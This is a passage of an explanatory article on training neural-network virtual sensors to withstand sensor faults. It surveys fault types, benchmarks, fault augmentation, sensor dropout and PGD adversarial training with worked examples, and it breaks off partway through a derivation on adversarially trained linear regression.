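# Training neural networks to withstand sensor faults: simulated faults and adversarial training

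## What happens to a neural network's estimate when a sensor fails?

A learned estimator is a model, often a neural network, trained to output a physical quantity from the readings of sensors that measure other things. When it replaces a physical sensor, engineers also call it a virtual sensor. For example, a learned estimator can output a car's sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Stability control uses this angle to decide which wheels to brake in a skid. Instruments that measure it directly cost too much for consumer cars, but engineers can train a network to estimate it from the wheel speed, steering angle and acceleration sensors that cars already have. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) built such a network for a modified Lexus that drives itself.

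Besides saving money, estimating a reading from other instruments can provide a backup for a physical sensor. Brandl (2020), in *Techniques for effective virtual sensor development and implementation*, starts from the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019. The accidents had several causes, but the central one was a faulty sensor for the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Airliners guard against such faults with duplicate hardware. Small drones may lack the room, power or weight allowance for it, but they could use an estimate computed from other instruments as a second source.

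The estimator still depends on physical sensors, which can fail. A sensor fault is a deviation of a reading from the true value beyond the sensor's normal noise, whatever the physical cause. The network computes an estimate from a faulty reading as it would from any other, and nothing in the output indicates that something is wrong.

### What the network receives

A network of this kind usually takes in a window of recent readings, a table with $T$ time steps and $C$ channels, one per sensor signal. For the battery data in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), the window has 120 time steps and 7 channels, and the network outputs one number, the battery's state of charge.

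Channels come in different units, so engineers normalise them first. From each reading they subtract the channel's mean $\mu_c$ over the training data, and they divide the result by the channel's standard deviation $\sigma_c$:

$$z_{t,c} = \frac{x_{t,c} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

After this step, an error of 1 equals one standard deviation on every channel, so faults in volts, degrees and metres per second can be measured on the same scale. Zero now represents the channel's average, which is often not what a dead sensor outputs.

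### The standard faults

Most of the terms for sensor faults come from two surveys. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) sorts the failures of eight types of aerospace sensor into five behaviours: bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard fault. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) gives a similar list for environmental monitoring, without scaling but with outliers and trimming. Brandt and colleagues merged the two lists in their 2025 paper. In the table, $x_t$ is the reading a healthy sensor would give at time $t$.

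| Fault | Faulty reading | One physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $x_t + b$, with $b$ constant | A temperature probe comes partly unstuck from a surface and sits cooler than the surface does |
| Drift | $x_t + d(t)$, with $d$ changing over time | Long exposure to heat shifts a resistance thermometer, by as much as several degrees a year |
| Scaling | $a \cdot x_t$ | The crystal in an accelerometer cracks and produces a weaker signal |
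| Excess noise | $x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with the variance of $\varepsilon_t$ far above normal | Stray magnetic fields disturb a magnetic position sensor |
| Outliers | $x_t + m_t \delta_t$, with $m_t = 1$ at random moments and 0 otherwise | A camera flash goes off near a light sensor |
| Trimming (saturation) | $\min(\max(x_t, l), u)$ | The true value leaves the range $[l, u]$ that the sensor can register |
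| Hard fault (stuck value) | $C$, a constant | A lead wire loses contact and the output falls to zero, or the output jams at some other value |

The categories describe how a fault behaves, whatever its cause. A bias can come from bad calibration, a short circuit or a change in temperature, and the network receives the same shifted numbers in each case. Simulating a fault therefore requires only its formula, but realistic sizes are harder to determine. Balaban and colleagues collected magnitudes from the literature and found biases of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, with a median of 20%, and scale factors of 0.3 to 0.7 or 2.5 to 4.8. They also noted that few real sensor faults have been recorded, so these ranges are based on a handful of papers.

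Some failures happen after the sensor takes its reading. Radio links lose messages in wind and rain. Most protocols also discard garbled messages, as Jesus and colleagues point out, so corruption in transit usually causes a missing reading. Other readings arrive late or carry the wrong timestamp. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes missing data and timing errors alongside value faults in its test suite, SensorFault-Bench. The suite simulates timing errors by stretching or compressing part of a channel's history.

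### Measuring the damage

Three numbers describe how an estimator copes. Clean error is its error when every sensor works normally, and error under fault is its error when one or more input sensors are faulty. The third is their ratio:

$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{error under fault}}{\text{clean error}}$$

A value of 1 means no loss. Brandt and colleagues computed it with a benchmark they built, MuViS-C, which covers nine datasets. They split drift, scaling and trimming into two variants each, making ten fault types, and applied every type to every channel at twenty severities. At full severity, a bias is three standard deviations. They corrupted one channel at a time, so the benchmark does not cover common-cause faults, where one event corrupts several sensors.

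ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error on healthy data in six of the nine datasets, but its error grew by the largest factor under fault. That factor averaged 2.1 across datasets and was 9.2 on the battery data. Windmann and colleagues saw the same tendency in forecasting, where the model predicts future values. They found that architectures with the lowest error on healthy data can degrade sharply when a sensor fails.

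The ratio can mislead on its own, though. On heart-rate data from a wristband, ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, a relative degradation of 2.2. XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, had a lower ratio of 1.3, but only because its error was high to begin with and rose from 9.5 to 12.4. ModernTCN would still be the better heart-rate estimator of the two.

### Why healthy training data give no protection

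Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average squared error over the $N$ examples in the training set:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f_\theta(X_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Here $X_i$ is a window of readings, $y_i$ the correct output and $f_\theta$ the network. If every $X_i$ comes from healthy sensors, this sum doesn't include the network's output on any faulty window, so two networks that differ only on faulty windows get the same score. Training may even make the network less robust to faults, because relying heavily on the most precise sensor often gives the lowest error on healthy data.

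Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, one with a typical random error of 0.1° and the other with 0.3°. The weighted average with the smallest clean error gives the better thermometer a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, for an error of about 0.095°. If the better thermometer then develops a bias of 1°, the estimate shifts by 0.9°, and relative degradation is about 9.5. A plain average of the two would have a clean error of 0.158° and an error under fault of 0.52°, a degradation of 3.3. Training on healthy data favors the first set of weights because their clean error is lower and the fault never enters the calculation. The example also suggests a tradeoff, since the plain average withstands the fault better but is less accurate when both thermometers work properly.

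### Plausible readings and obvious dropouts

A simple check can flag a channel that goes blank, and the system can then ignore the estimate or fill the gap with something harmless. A biased, stuck or badly timed channel is harder to catch because its readings can still look plausible. Balaban and colleagues call fault signals "tame" when they stay close to the normal range and correlate with it. They trained a small neural network to recognise faults on an electromechanical actuator, and it did worst where the faulty signal most resembled the healthy one. It often classified small biases as healthy data. With scale factors close to one, the overall share of faults that the network detected but could not identify rose as high as 29%.

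Plausible faults can also do more harm to the output. In the Lexus, Brandt and colleagues corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time while a network trained without faults estimated the sideslip angle. A constant offset produced large errors, but replacing the sensor's signal with its average had minimal effect. An offset wheel speed suggests a motion the car is not making, whereas the average is at least a typical value.

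*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that steer a robot arm from camera images, either blacking out one camera or freezing it on its last frame. When the fixed camera overlooking the scene went black, the two models still completed 28.9% and 51.6% of simulated tasks, but when it froze, they completed only 5.8% to 9.3%. After the wrist camera froze, the arm's commanded direction almost exactly matched the one commanded with a working camera for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 the two were almost unrelated. The frozen image was still nearly correct at first, so the fault didn't show until the arm had moved. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, however, the robots dropped the object more often with a black image than with a frozen one. These models choose actions rather than estimate a quantity, so the result supports the point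 about estimators only by analogy.

### An early test on an aircraft estimator

In *Sensitivity Analysis of a Neural Network based Avionic System* (2018), Brandl, Battipede and colleagues in Turin tested a neural estimator against injected faults, and their results complicate the account above. The estimator is a virtual sensor for an aircraft's angle of attack and sideslip angle. A simple linear formula first estimates the angle, and a small network then adds a correction computed from that estimate, air pressure, pitch rate, attitude, acceleration and vertical speed.

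The group simulated the whole chain of instruments. They modelled the sensors' own noise on two hours of readings from a unit at rest, and a second, stronger noise on recordings from flight tests. Then they ran 36 simulations, 18 with each kind of noise, and injected the same sequence of faults:

- The satellite-navigation receiver lost all satellites from 16 to 46 seconds, some of them from 60 to 90 seconds, and stopped updating its position filter from 100 to 130 seconds.
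- The accelerometers began to warm up at 50 seconds.
- The accelerometers' output dropped to zero at 150 seconds.

Only the last fault clearly damaged the estimate. The error in the angle of attack reached 5.4° with sensor noise and 4.5° with flight noise, which the group judged unacceptable for such an instrument. In Brandl's later table of published estimators, 17 of the 24 angle-of-attack entries list an uncertainty of 1.2° or less. The satellite faults did not visibly worsen the estimate, because a filter upstream of the network bridged the gaps with inertial measurements. The warming did not either, until the group made the accelerometers a hundred times more sensitive to temperature in a separate run, and the error climbed to 5° within 100 seconds.

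The only fault that clearly hurt was a dropout, which is supposed to be an easy kind of fault. This is probably because the vertical accelerometer reads about 1 g in level flight, so a reading of zero corresponds to free fall. In the Lexus, by contrast, the dropout was a zero after normalisation, which corresponds to an average wheel speed. How much a dropout hurts depends on the value that fills the gap. A blank channel can throw a network off badly if nothing catches it first, but a fault this obvious can usually be caught.

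The group concluded that the estimator was robust to most of the faults, but this deserves some caution because they did not test a constant bias or an accelerometer stuck at a believable value, and each satellite fault lasted only 30 seconds. The simulated conditions were also easier than real ones, and Brandl reports that performance dropped once the system was installed on an aircraft.

### Noise, faults and attacks

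Three kinds of input error call for different treatment. Ordinary noise is always present and within the sensor's specification. The training data already contains it, so the network has learned to average over it. An accidental fault lies outside that range and is mostly absent from the data. In deliberate manipulation, an attacker chooses false readings for the damage they will do, and may coordinate them across sensors to get past simple checks. Security measures such as cryptographic signatures address tampering with messages in transit, but not physical faults in the sensor, such as a cracked crystal.

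Two defences change how the network is trained. Fault augmentation adds copies of the training data that contain simulated sensor faults but keep the correct outputs, so the network learns to give the right answer from a damaged input. Adversarial training, which comes from research on deliberate attacks, trains the network on the input errors within a stated limit that most worsen its current estimates.

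## How are simulated faults added to training data, and why does it help?

Most engineers have plenty of recordings from healthy sensors, along with the correct output for each, but few have enough recordings of real sensor faults to train a network. Fault augmentation makes up for the shortage by corrupting copies of the healthy recordings. Each corrupted copy keeps the same correct output, because a faulty sensor doesn't change the quantity that the network estimates. For example, a car's sideslip angle stays the same when a wheel-speed sensor starts to read too high.

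### The procedure

To make one faulty training example:

1. Take a window of healthy readings $X$ and its correct output $y$.
2. Choose a fault type, such as a bias or a stuck value.
3. Choose the channel or channels that will carry the fault.
4. Choose a severity, for example a bias of two standard deviations.
5. Choose when the fault starts and how long it lasts.
6. Apply the fault's formula to those readings, which gives a corrupted window $\tilde{X}$, and pair it with the original $y$.

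In a battery window of 120 time steps, the program might add 2 to one normalised channel from step 40 to the end. The correct state of charge, say 63%, stays the same.

The network then trains on healthy and corrupted windows together. If a share $q$ of the windows is faulty, training minimises

$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(X)-y)^2\big] + q\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(\tilde{X})-y)^2\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and over the random choices in steps 2 to 5. Ordinary training is the case $q = 0$. With $q$ above zero, a network that gives a wild answer to a faulty window gets a worse score, and training adjusts the parameters to improve it. The program can draw new faults on every pass through the data, so that the network receives the same window with many different faults.

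### What each choice controls

The share $q$ sets the balance between accuracy on healthy windows and accuracy on faulty ones. Engineers usually set it far above the real frequency of faults. If a sensor fails once in a thousand hours and the training data have the same proportion of faults, the second term is almost zero and barely affects training.

The network learns to handle the types of fault that the program simulates, and to do without the sensors whose channels are corrupted. The corrupted channel has to vary from one example to the next. Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* that if the same signals are always corrupted, the network can learn to ignore them. A program can also corrupt several channels at once. In Windmann and colleagues' tests for forecasting models,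 most faults spread to more channels as severity rises, up to half of those eligible.

Researchers have no agreed scale for fault severity. At the strongest setting in those forecasting tests, drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations, a single spike reaches 7.5, excess noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a scaled channel shrinks to a quarter of its amplitude. In MuViS-C, the strongest bias is three standard deviations. Windmann and colleagues chose their limits to make datasets comparable rather than to match real faults, and an engineer with records of real faults can adjust them.

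The timing of simulated faults matters because a fault that begins inside the window of readings causes a visible jump, while one that began earlier shifts every reading in the window equally. If all simulated faults start in the middle of the window, a network may learn to detect only the jump and miss faults that began earlier. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) describes a program that avoids this by inserting faults into flight data at random moments and for random durations within every 60 seconds.

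For some instruments, engineers can derive the type and size of a fault from its physical cause. A Pitot tube, the forward-facing tube that measures an aircraft's airspeed, can clog with ice or rain. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022) therefore simulates airspeed readings that are 50% to 100% too low. It also simulates sideslip readings that are off by 5° to 10° in either direction. Both aircraft papers train networks to detect faults, so the correct output for a corrupted window is the name of the fault. An estimator can train on the same corrupted windows, but its correct output is the true physical quantity.

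### Sensor dropout and noise injection

Two older techniques are special cases of this procedure. In noise injection, the fault is a small random error on every channel at every time step. In sensor dropout, the program blanks whole channels at random for the entire window:

$$\tilde{X}_c = m_c X_c, \qquad m_c = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sensor dropout is easy to program because it requires no choice of severity or timing, only of $p$.

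Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, tested randomly dropping sensors during training on satellite and weather data, where clouds often hide the ground from optical satellites. They treated each data source as one sensor, so dropping the optical satellite blanked all of its channels together. One version dropped sensors with a fixed probability $p$. Another chose at random, for each batch of training examples, from all combinations with at least one working sensor, so the engineer doesn't have to choose $p$.

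They trained networks to identify crops and to estimate vegetation moisture and fine-particle pollution in five Chinese cities. Then they removed sensors from the test data. Error grew by a smaller factor in the networks trained with dropout than in an ordinary network that received each missing channel's training average in its place. On the two estimation tasks, the networks trained with dropout also made the most accurate estimates when a sensor was missing.

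The same networks did worse when every sensor was working. The table gives their scores without dropout and with dropout at a fixed probability. The score for crops is F1, which combines missed and false identifications. The score for the other tasks is $R^2$, the share of variation that the estimates explain. A score of 1 is perfect on both.

| Task | Ordinary training | Sensor dropout |
|---|---|---|
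| Crop type | 0.648 | 0.598 |
| Vegetation moisture | 0.714 | 0.655 |
| Fine-particle pollution | 0.917 | 0.525 |

Mena and colleagues suspect that the networks were trained on too few complete examples. The pollution data have three sensors, which gives seven possible combinations of working sensors, so in the version without a fixed probability all three work in only one batch out of seven. Performance on complete data also tended to fall as they raised the dropout probability, which fits this explanation.

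They did not determine why dropout made the networks more robust. A network may learn to compensate for a missing sensor using the others, or to ignore that sensor altogether. A network that ignores a sensor has a relative degradation of exactly 1 when the sensor fails, but it wastes the sensor's information whenever the sensor works.

Sensor dropout can help against errors other than blanks. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) trained networks to decide whether an eight-channel recording contains an event such as a small earthquake. During training, Kurosawa blanked each channel with a probability of 0.2 but always kept at least one, so about five in six training examples had at least one blank channel. Kurosawa then added noise with about three times the power of the signal. The network trained with dropout scored 0.899 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is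 perfect, while an otherwise identical network trained without it scored 0.603.

Kurosawa concludes that dropout is the main cause of this robustness to noise, but it can't be the only one. Convolutional networks trained with the same dropout scored just 0.53 to 0.57, even though the noise was weaker. The main network seems to have needed dropout to withstand noise, but dropout alone doesn't seem to have been enough in other networks.

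### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The theory of noise injection goes back to the 1990s. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small random input errors do to training. Suppose that each input $x_i$ receives an error $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, independent of the errors on the other inputs. If the errors are small, the output changes by approximately

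$$f(x+\xi) - f(x) \approx \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Squaring the total error produces cross terms, but these average to zero because the input errors are independent and have mean zero. For the purposes of training, what remains is

$$\text{average error with noise} \approx \text{average error without noise} + \eta^2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

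A more exact expansion also contains a term with the network's second derivatives. Bishop showed that, to the same order of approximation, this term vanishes for the network that training would ideally produce, because that network's output for each input equals the average correct output for that input.

The sum on the right measures how strongly the output responds to each input. Adding small noise is therefore like training on healthy data with a penalty on sensitivity, and the variance of the noise sets the strength of the penalty. If a sensor fault shifts a reading by a small amount $b$, the estimate shifts by roughly $b$ times the derivative with respect to that input, so a smaller derivative reduces the effect of the fault.

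The result holds only for errors that are small, average to zero and are uncorrelated between inputs. Sensor faults often break all three conditions. A biased channel, for example, is wrong in the same direction at every time step. Suppose a network averages 120 readings from one sensor. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts that average by only about 0.09, because most of the errors cancel, while a constant bias of 1 shifts it by 1. Adding independent noise during training therefore changes the network little, and preparing it for a lasting fault requires training data with errors that persist across time steps.

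### Why deletion spreads reliance over sensors

Blanking a channel is a large change, so Bishop's approximation doesn't cover it. For a linear estimator, however, the calculation is exact. Let the estimate be $\sum_i w_i x_i$ and let each input be blank with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average squared error for one example is then

$$\Big((1-p)\sum_i w_i x_i - y\Big)^2 + p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

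The last term is a penalty on the squared contribution of each sensor. Suppose two sensors give the same reading when both are healthy. A weight of 1 on one of them then works as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. The sum of squared weights is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so training with dropout favours the even split. If one sensor then goes blank, the estimate loses half of their joint contribution instead of possibly all of it.

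Wolf and Martin (2005) described this effect in *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out*, an early report on training with corrupted copies of the data. The learning algorithm has no information about which parts of the data are reliable, and the classifier it produces is redundant. They noted that this seems to conflict with the usual reading of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest model that fits. A redundant model uses more inputs than it needs when all of them are working.

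### An example with three sensors

A small calculation shows how augmentation changes an estimator. Three sensors measure the same quantity, with noise standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. A linear estimator combines their readings with weights that sum to one. Its squared error is smallest when each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that sensor's error.

Now suppose 30% of the training windows have an offset of +1 or −1 on one randomly chosen sensor. Each sensor then has an offset in 10% of the windows, which adds $0.1 \times 1^2 = 0.1$ to the variance of its error.

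| Sensor | Variance, healthy data | Weight | Variance, with simulated faults | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

On healthy data, the other sensors' variance is nine times the first sensor's. Once the data include faults, it is less than twice the first sensor's, because the best sensor fails as often as the rest. An offset of 1 on the first sensor now moves the estimate by 0.46 instead of 0.82, but the error on healthy data is somewhat higher. The same offset on the second or third sensor moves the estimate by 0.27 instead of 0.09, because the weights must sum to one and reducing the first sensor's weight increases the others'.

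A linear estimator's three weights sum to one, so at least one of them must be a third or more. An offset of 1 on that sensor shifts the estimate by at least a third, however many faults the training data contain.

A nonlinear network can do better than the linear estimator because it can weight each sensor according to what the others read. Suppose the true temperature is 20° and the sensors read 21°, 20.1° and 19.9°. The linear estimator trained on faults outputs about 20.5°. The middle reading, 20.1°, is much closer, and a neural network can learn a similar function that discounts the reading that disagrees. Augmented data contain many examples of such disagreement, which are rare in healthy data. Small offsets are harder to detect. If the first sensor is off by only 0.2°, the error is indistinguishable from the noise in the other two.

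### Random or worst-case deletion?

Random deletion treats every sensor as equally likely to fail. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, warned that this may be the wrong model of what happens after training. Instead of guessing which inputs would disappear, they built a linear classifier to withstand the worst deletion. They set this up as a game between two players. One chooses the weights $w$, and the other deletes the $K$ inputs from each training example whose loss does the most damage:

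$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{|D|=K} \ell\big(w \cdot x_i^{(-D)},\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, and $x_i^{(-D)}$ is example $i$ with the inputs in the set $D$ replaced by zero. The full version also has a term that keeps the weights small. For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the $K$ inputs that contribute most to the correct answer.

In a toy problem with 20 inputs, one far more informative than the rest, they deleted that input from a growing share of the test examples. An ordinary classifier's error rose with that share, but the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from images of handwritten digits, the robust classifier also lost less accuracy than the ordinary one.

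The choice of $K$ mattered. For telling fours from sevens with 50 random pixels missing, the best value was 25, presumably because random deletion seldom hits the most important pixels. Training against the 50 worst deletions would have prepared the classifier for a much harsher test. Globerson and Roweis compared their method only with ordinary training, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it beats training on random deletions.

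The method also doesn't quite match sensor faults, because its opponent can delete different inputs from each example, while a broken sensor's input is missing from every example. The researchers formulated a version that deletes the same inputs from every example, but found no efficient way to solve it unless the number of possible combinations of deleted inputs was small.

Suppose that in the three-sensor example, the simulated offset still occurs in 30% of the windows but always falls on the sensor with the largest weight. The best weights are then exactly one third each, because raising one sensor above a third would put every fault on that sensor. With random faults, the first sensor had a weight of 0.46, because it is the most precise and fails no more often than the others.

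### Predicting wear in Bosch fuel systems

The 2018 study by Shekar and colleagues began with engineers at Bosch who wanted to predict wear in a car's fuel system. Several standard algorithms, including decision trees and random forests, relied on much the same small set of signals, so a single broken sensor could spoil the prediction. The group instead used a neural network with 149 input signals and three hidden layers, which assigned each snapshot of a vehicle to one of seven health states. Their data contained 4 million snapshots. They trained the network on data from one time of year and tested it on data from another.

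They compared two kinds of simulated fault. Some networks trained on snapshots with 20 to 140 signals set to zero. Others trained on snapshots with 20 to 140 signals replaced by random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- With 140 signals at zero, the accuracy of a network trained on intact data fell to 0.5. One health state makes up 47% of the data, so always giving that answer would do almost as well.
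- A network trained with 80 signals at zero still reached an accuracy of about 0.85 when 100 signals were at zero.
- When random values replaced the signals, the accuracy of all the networks trained on zeros began to fall much earlier.
- A network trained with 80 random signals reached 0.88 when 40 signals were random.

The networks trained on random values also coped well with zeros, so they were protected against more kinds of fault than the networks trained on zeros. The group attributes this to some of the random values being near zero. Another likely reason is that a wrong value raises or lowers the sums in the network's next layer, whereas a zero adds nothing to them. A network that can handle those shifts can probably also handle a missing input. Wrong values therefore look like the better choice for an engineer who can simulate only one of the two faults.

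The simulated faults were simpler than real ones in at least one respect. Some of the 149 signals were values that the vehicle calculates from its sensors. When a real sensor fails, the values calculated from it also go wrong, but the simulation corrupted each signal independently. The group also used accuracy on the test data to choose how many signals to corrupt, which makes the reported accuracies slightly optimistic. The best levels were about 40% to 50% of the signals when they were replaced with zeros and about 40% when they were replaced with random values.

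### Training on broken cameras

Camera faults usually affect large parts of the image at once. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 kinds of camera failure, including dirt, ice, rain, a broken lens, blur and wrong brightness. They used different settings for most of these, which gave 103 altered copies of every image. They trained three standard image networks on each of three sets of traffic-sign photographs, from Germany, Belgium and Italy, once on clean images only and once on clean and altered images together.

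Augmentation helped against every kind of failure. On the Italian signs, the hardest set, adding only images with simulated dirt raised one network's lowest accuracy on dirty images from 0.74 to 0.96. The group repeated this with each failure, and for nearly all of them the largest gain came from training on the same failure. The exception was condensation, where images with a broken lens helped more. Ice remained difficult even after training on the full set of failures, and accuracy on the Italian signs fell as low as 0.894 when ice covered much of the sign.

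More surprisingly, accuracy on clean images also rose, whereas it fell in the satellite data. The best networks' mistakes fell from 82 to 0 out of 12,570 for the German signs, from 46 to 9 out of 1,159 for the Italian ones and from 7 to 3 out of 2,505 for the Belgian ones. Some of this gain may come from the augmented networks having far more training, since both kinds of network made ten passes through their data and the augmented set was 104 times larger.

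Atif and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image influenced the answer, using four signs that only the augmented network classified correctly. The augmented network relied on a few strong features and the ordinary one on many weak ones. This differs from the effect expected from simulating the loss of separate sensors, which is to spread reliance over more inputs. Most camera failures alter the whole picture, so it may be better to depend on a few features that survive dirt and blur than on many that don't. However, four images are very few to judge by.

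The test applied the same 103 alterations used in training to different photographs. The results therefore show that the networks learned to handle these failures on new images, but not whether they can handle other camera failures.

### Faulty air data in aircraft

Aircraft estimators also depend on their most informative reading, as in the three-sensor example. Mersha, Jansen and Ma (2023), in *Angle of attack prediction using recurrent neural networks in flight conditions*, estimated the angle of attack of an F-16 fighter with several recurrent networks, which process readings one time step after another. A simple recurrent network gave good estimates when the velocity reading was faulty, either alone or together with pitch rate. It did poorly when the measured angle of attack, the input closest to the answer, was faulty. Adding a gated recurrent unit, a layer that can retain information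 for longer, lowered the mean squared error in that case by 4.3 and raised the correlation with the true angle by 0.12. A network's design evidently affects its robustness, as its training data do.

Koopman and Zammit-Mangion (2023), in *AI for real-time tolerance to critical flight data errors in large aircraft*, included corrupted readings in the training. They trained one network both to steer a large aircraft safely through a sensor failure, which it learned by trial and error, and to reconstruct the correct readings from faulty ones. In tests with a partially blocked Pitot tube, including some in a stall, the system detected the fault after 2.5 seconds on average. Its reconstructed airspeed had a typical error of less than 6 feet per second (about 3.6 knots). The system also did better than a version without the reconstruction task, so learning to correct the readings seems to have helped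 with the steering. However, the tests covered only the blocked tube, a fault engineers have long known to expect.

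## How does adversarial training protect an estimator, and is random noise enough?

Fault augmentation prepares a network for the faults that someone thought to simulate, but adversarial training needs no list of faults. The engineer sets a limit on the size of input errors, and a search finds the errors within that limit that most degrade the current network's estimates. The network trains on those errors, and the search then runs again on the updated network.

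### The min-max objective

For a model that outputs a number, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \big(f_\theta(X_i+\delta) - y_i\big)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is an input error with one entry for each reading in the window, and the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the input errors that the network should withstand. The inner maximum is the largest squared error that any $\delta \in \mathcal{S}$ can cause on window $i$, and the outer minimum chooses the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case errors. The correct output $y_i$ stays the same, as in fault augmentation. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the zero error, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Globerson and Roweis used the same kind of minimax problem for their classifier, but their adversary deleted inputs instead of shifting them.

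The most common perturbation set limits each reading separately:

$$|\delta_{t,c}| \le \varepsilon_c \quad \text{for every time step } t \text{ and channel } c$$

Researchers call the limit $\varepsilon$ the radius. It can differ between channels, since some sensors are more precise than others. Within these limits, the error can follow any pattern over time and across channels, including patterns that no physical fault would produce.

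### How PGD searches for the worst error

No simple formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training relies on a search. For a window $X$ with correct output $y$, PGD works as follows:

1. Add a random error from the perturbation set to the readings.
2. Compute how the squared error would change if each reading rose slightly. This gradient comes from the same backward pass through the network that ordinary training uses to adjust the parameters.
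3. Move every reading by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the squared error.
4. Bring any reading that has passed its limit back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the network's parameters using the final window and the original $y$.

With the same limit on every reading, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \big(f_\theta(X+\delta)-y\big)^2\Big)$$

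The fast gradient sign method, which is older and needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the healthy window. Taking several smaller steps instead lets the search change direction as the gradient changes.

The random start matters for an estimator because the gradient of the squared error is $2(f_\theta - y)$ times the gradient of the output. This gradient is zero when the estimate is exactly right, so a search that began there would have no direction to follow. When the estimate is wrong, each step pushes it further in the direction of its existing error, although in a nonlinear network the larger error may lie in the other direction.

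An engineer can also direct the search toward only low or only high estimates. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, with a network that estimates how many cycles a simulated jet engine has left before it fails. The network takes in 50 time steps of 24 signals, and PGD could alter the 21 sensor signals but not the three control settings. On healthy data, the estimate was off by 13.4 cycles on average. When PGD could change each sensor signal by up to 2% of its range, a search for low estimates raised the average error to 34.2 cycles, and a search for high estimates raised it to 45.9. The high estimates are probably more dangerous because they could keep a worn engine in service.

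Each PGD step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so training with ten steps per update takes roughly eleven times as long.

The search can also miss the worst error, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity. A network that withstands every error PGD finds may still fail on one that a better search would find. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial errors by improving the search.

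### Why chance seldom finds the worst error

If the limit $\varepsilon$ on each reading's error is small enough, the network responds almost linearly to the errors. The estimate then shifts by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the error in reading $i$ and $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that reading. The shift is largest, about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, when every error has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its $g_i$. The effects of random errors have mixed signs, so they mostly cancel.

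Suppose again that a network averages 120 readings from one sensor, each off by at most 1. If the errors are random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average typically shifts by about 0.05. If every reading is off by 1 in the same direction, the average shifts by 1, or 19 times as much. Even a shift of 0.5 would be 9.5 standard deviations from zero, so adding random noise to training windows would practically never produce one. With $n$ equally important readings, the worst shift is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical one, so the gap widens as the network takes in more readings.

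Such errors do happen, though. For the averaging network, the worst error is an offset of 1 on all 120 readings, which is an ordinary constant bias. PGD would find this fault even if no engineer had listed it.

In other networks the worst error takes other forms. If a network estimates a rate of change by subtracting the first reading from the last, a constant bias cancels out. The worst error is then −1 at the start and +1 at the end, which resembles a drift. In the engine estimator, the error that PGD found varied from one time step to the next, and Zhou and colleagues could not say in general which sensors were the most sensitive. Worst-case training therefore sometimes prepares a network for a real fault and sometimes for a pattern that no broken sensor would produce. Brau and colleagues call such errors attacks for convenience, but note that the mathematics applies whether or not anyone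 intends them.

### The exact result for linear regression

In linear regression the inner maximum has a formula, which shows what adversarial training does to an estimator's weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out its consequences in detail. Let the estimate be $w \cdot x$, the sum of each reading times its weight. An input error $\delta$ changes the estimate by $w \cdot \delta$. In the worst case, this change pushes the estimate further from the correct output, so it adds to the error that was already there:

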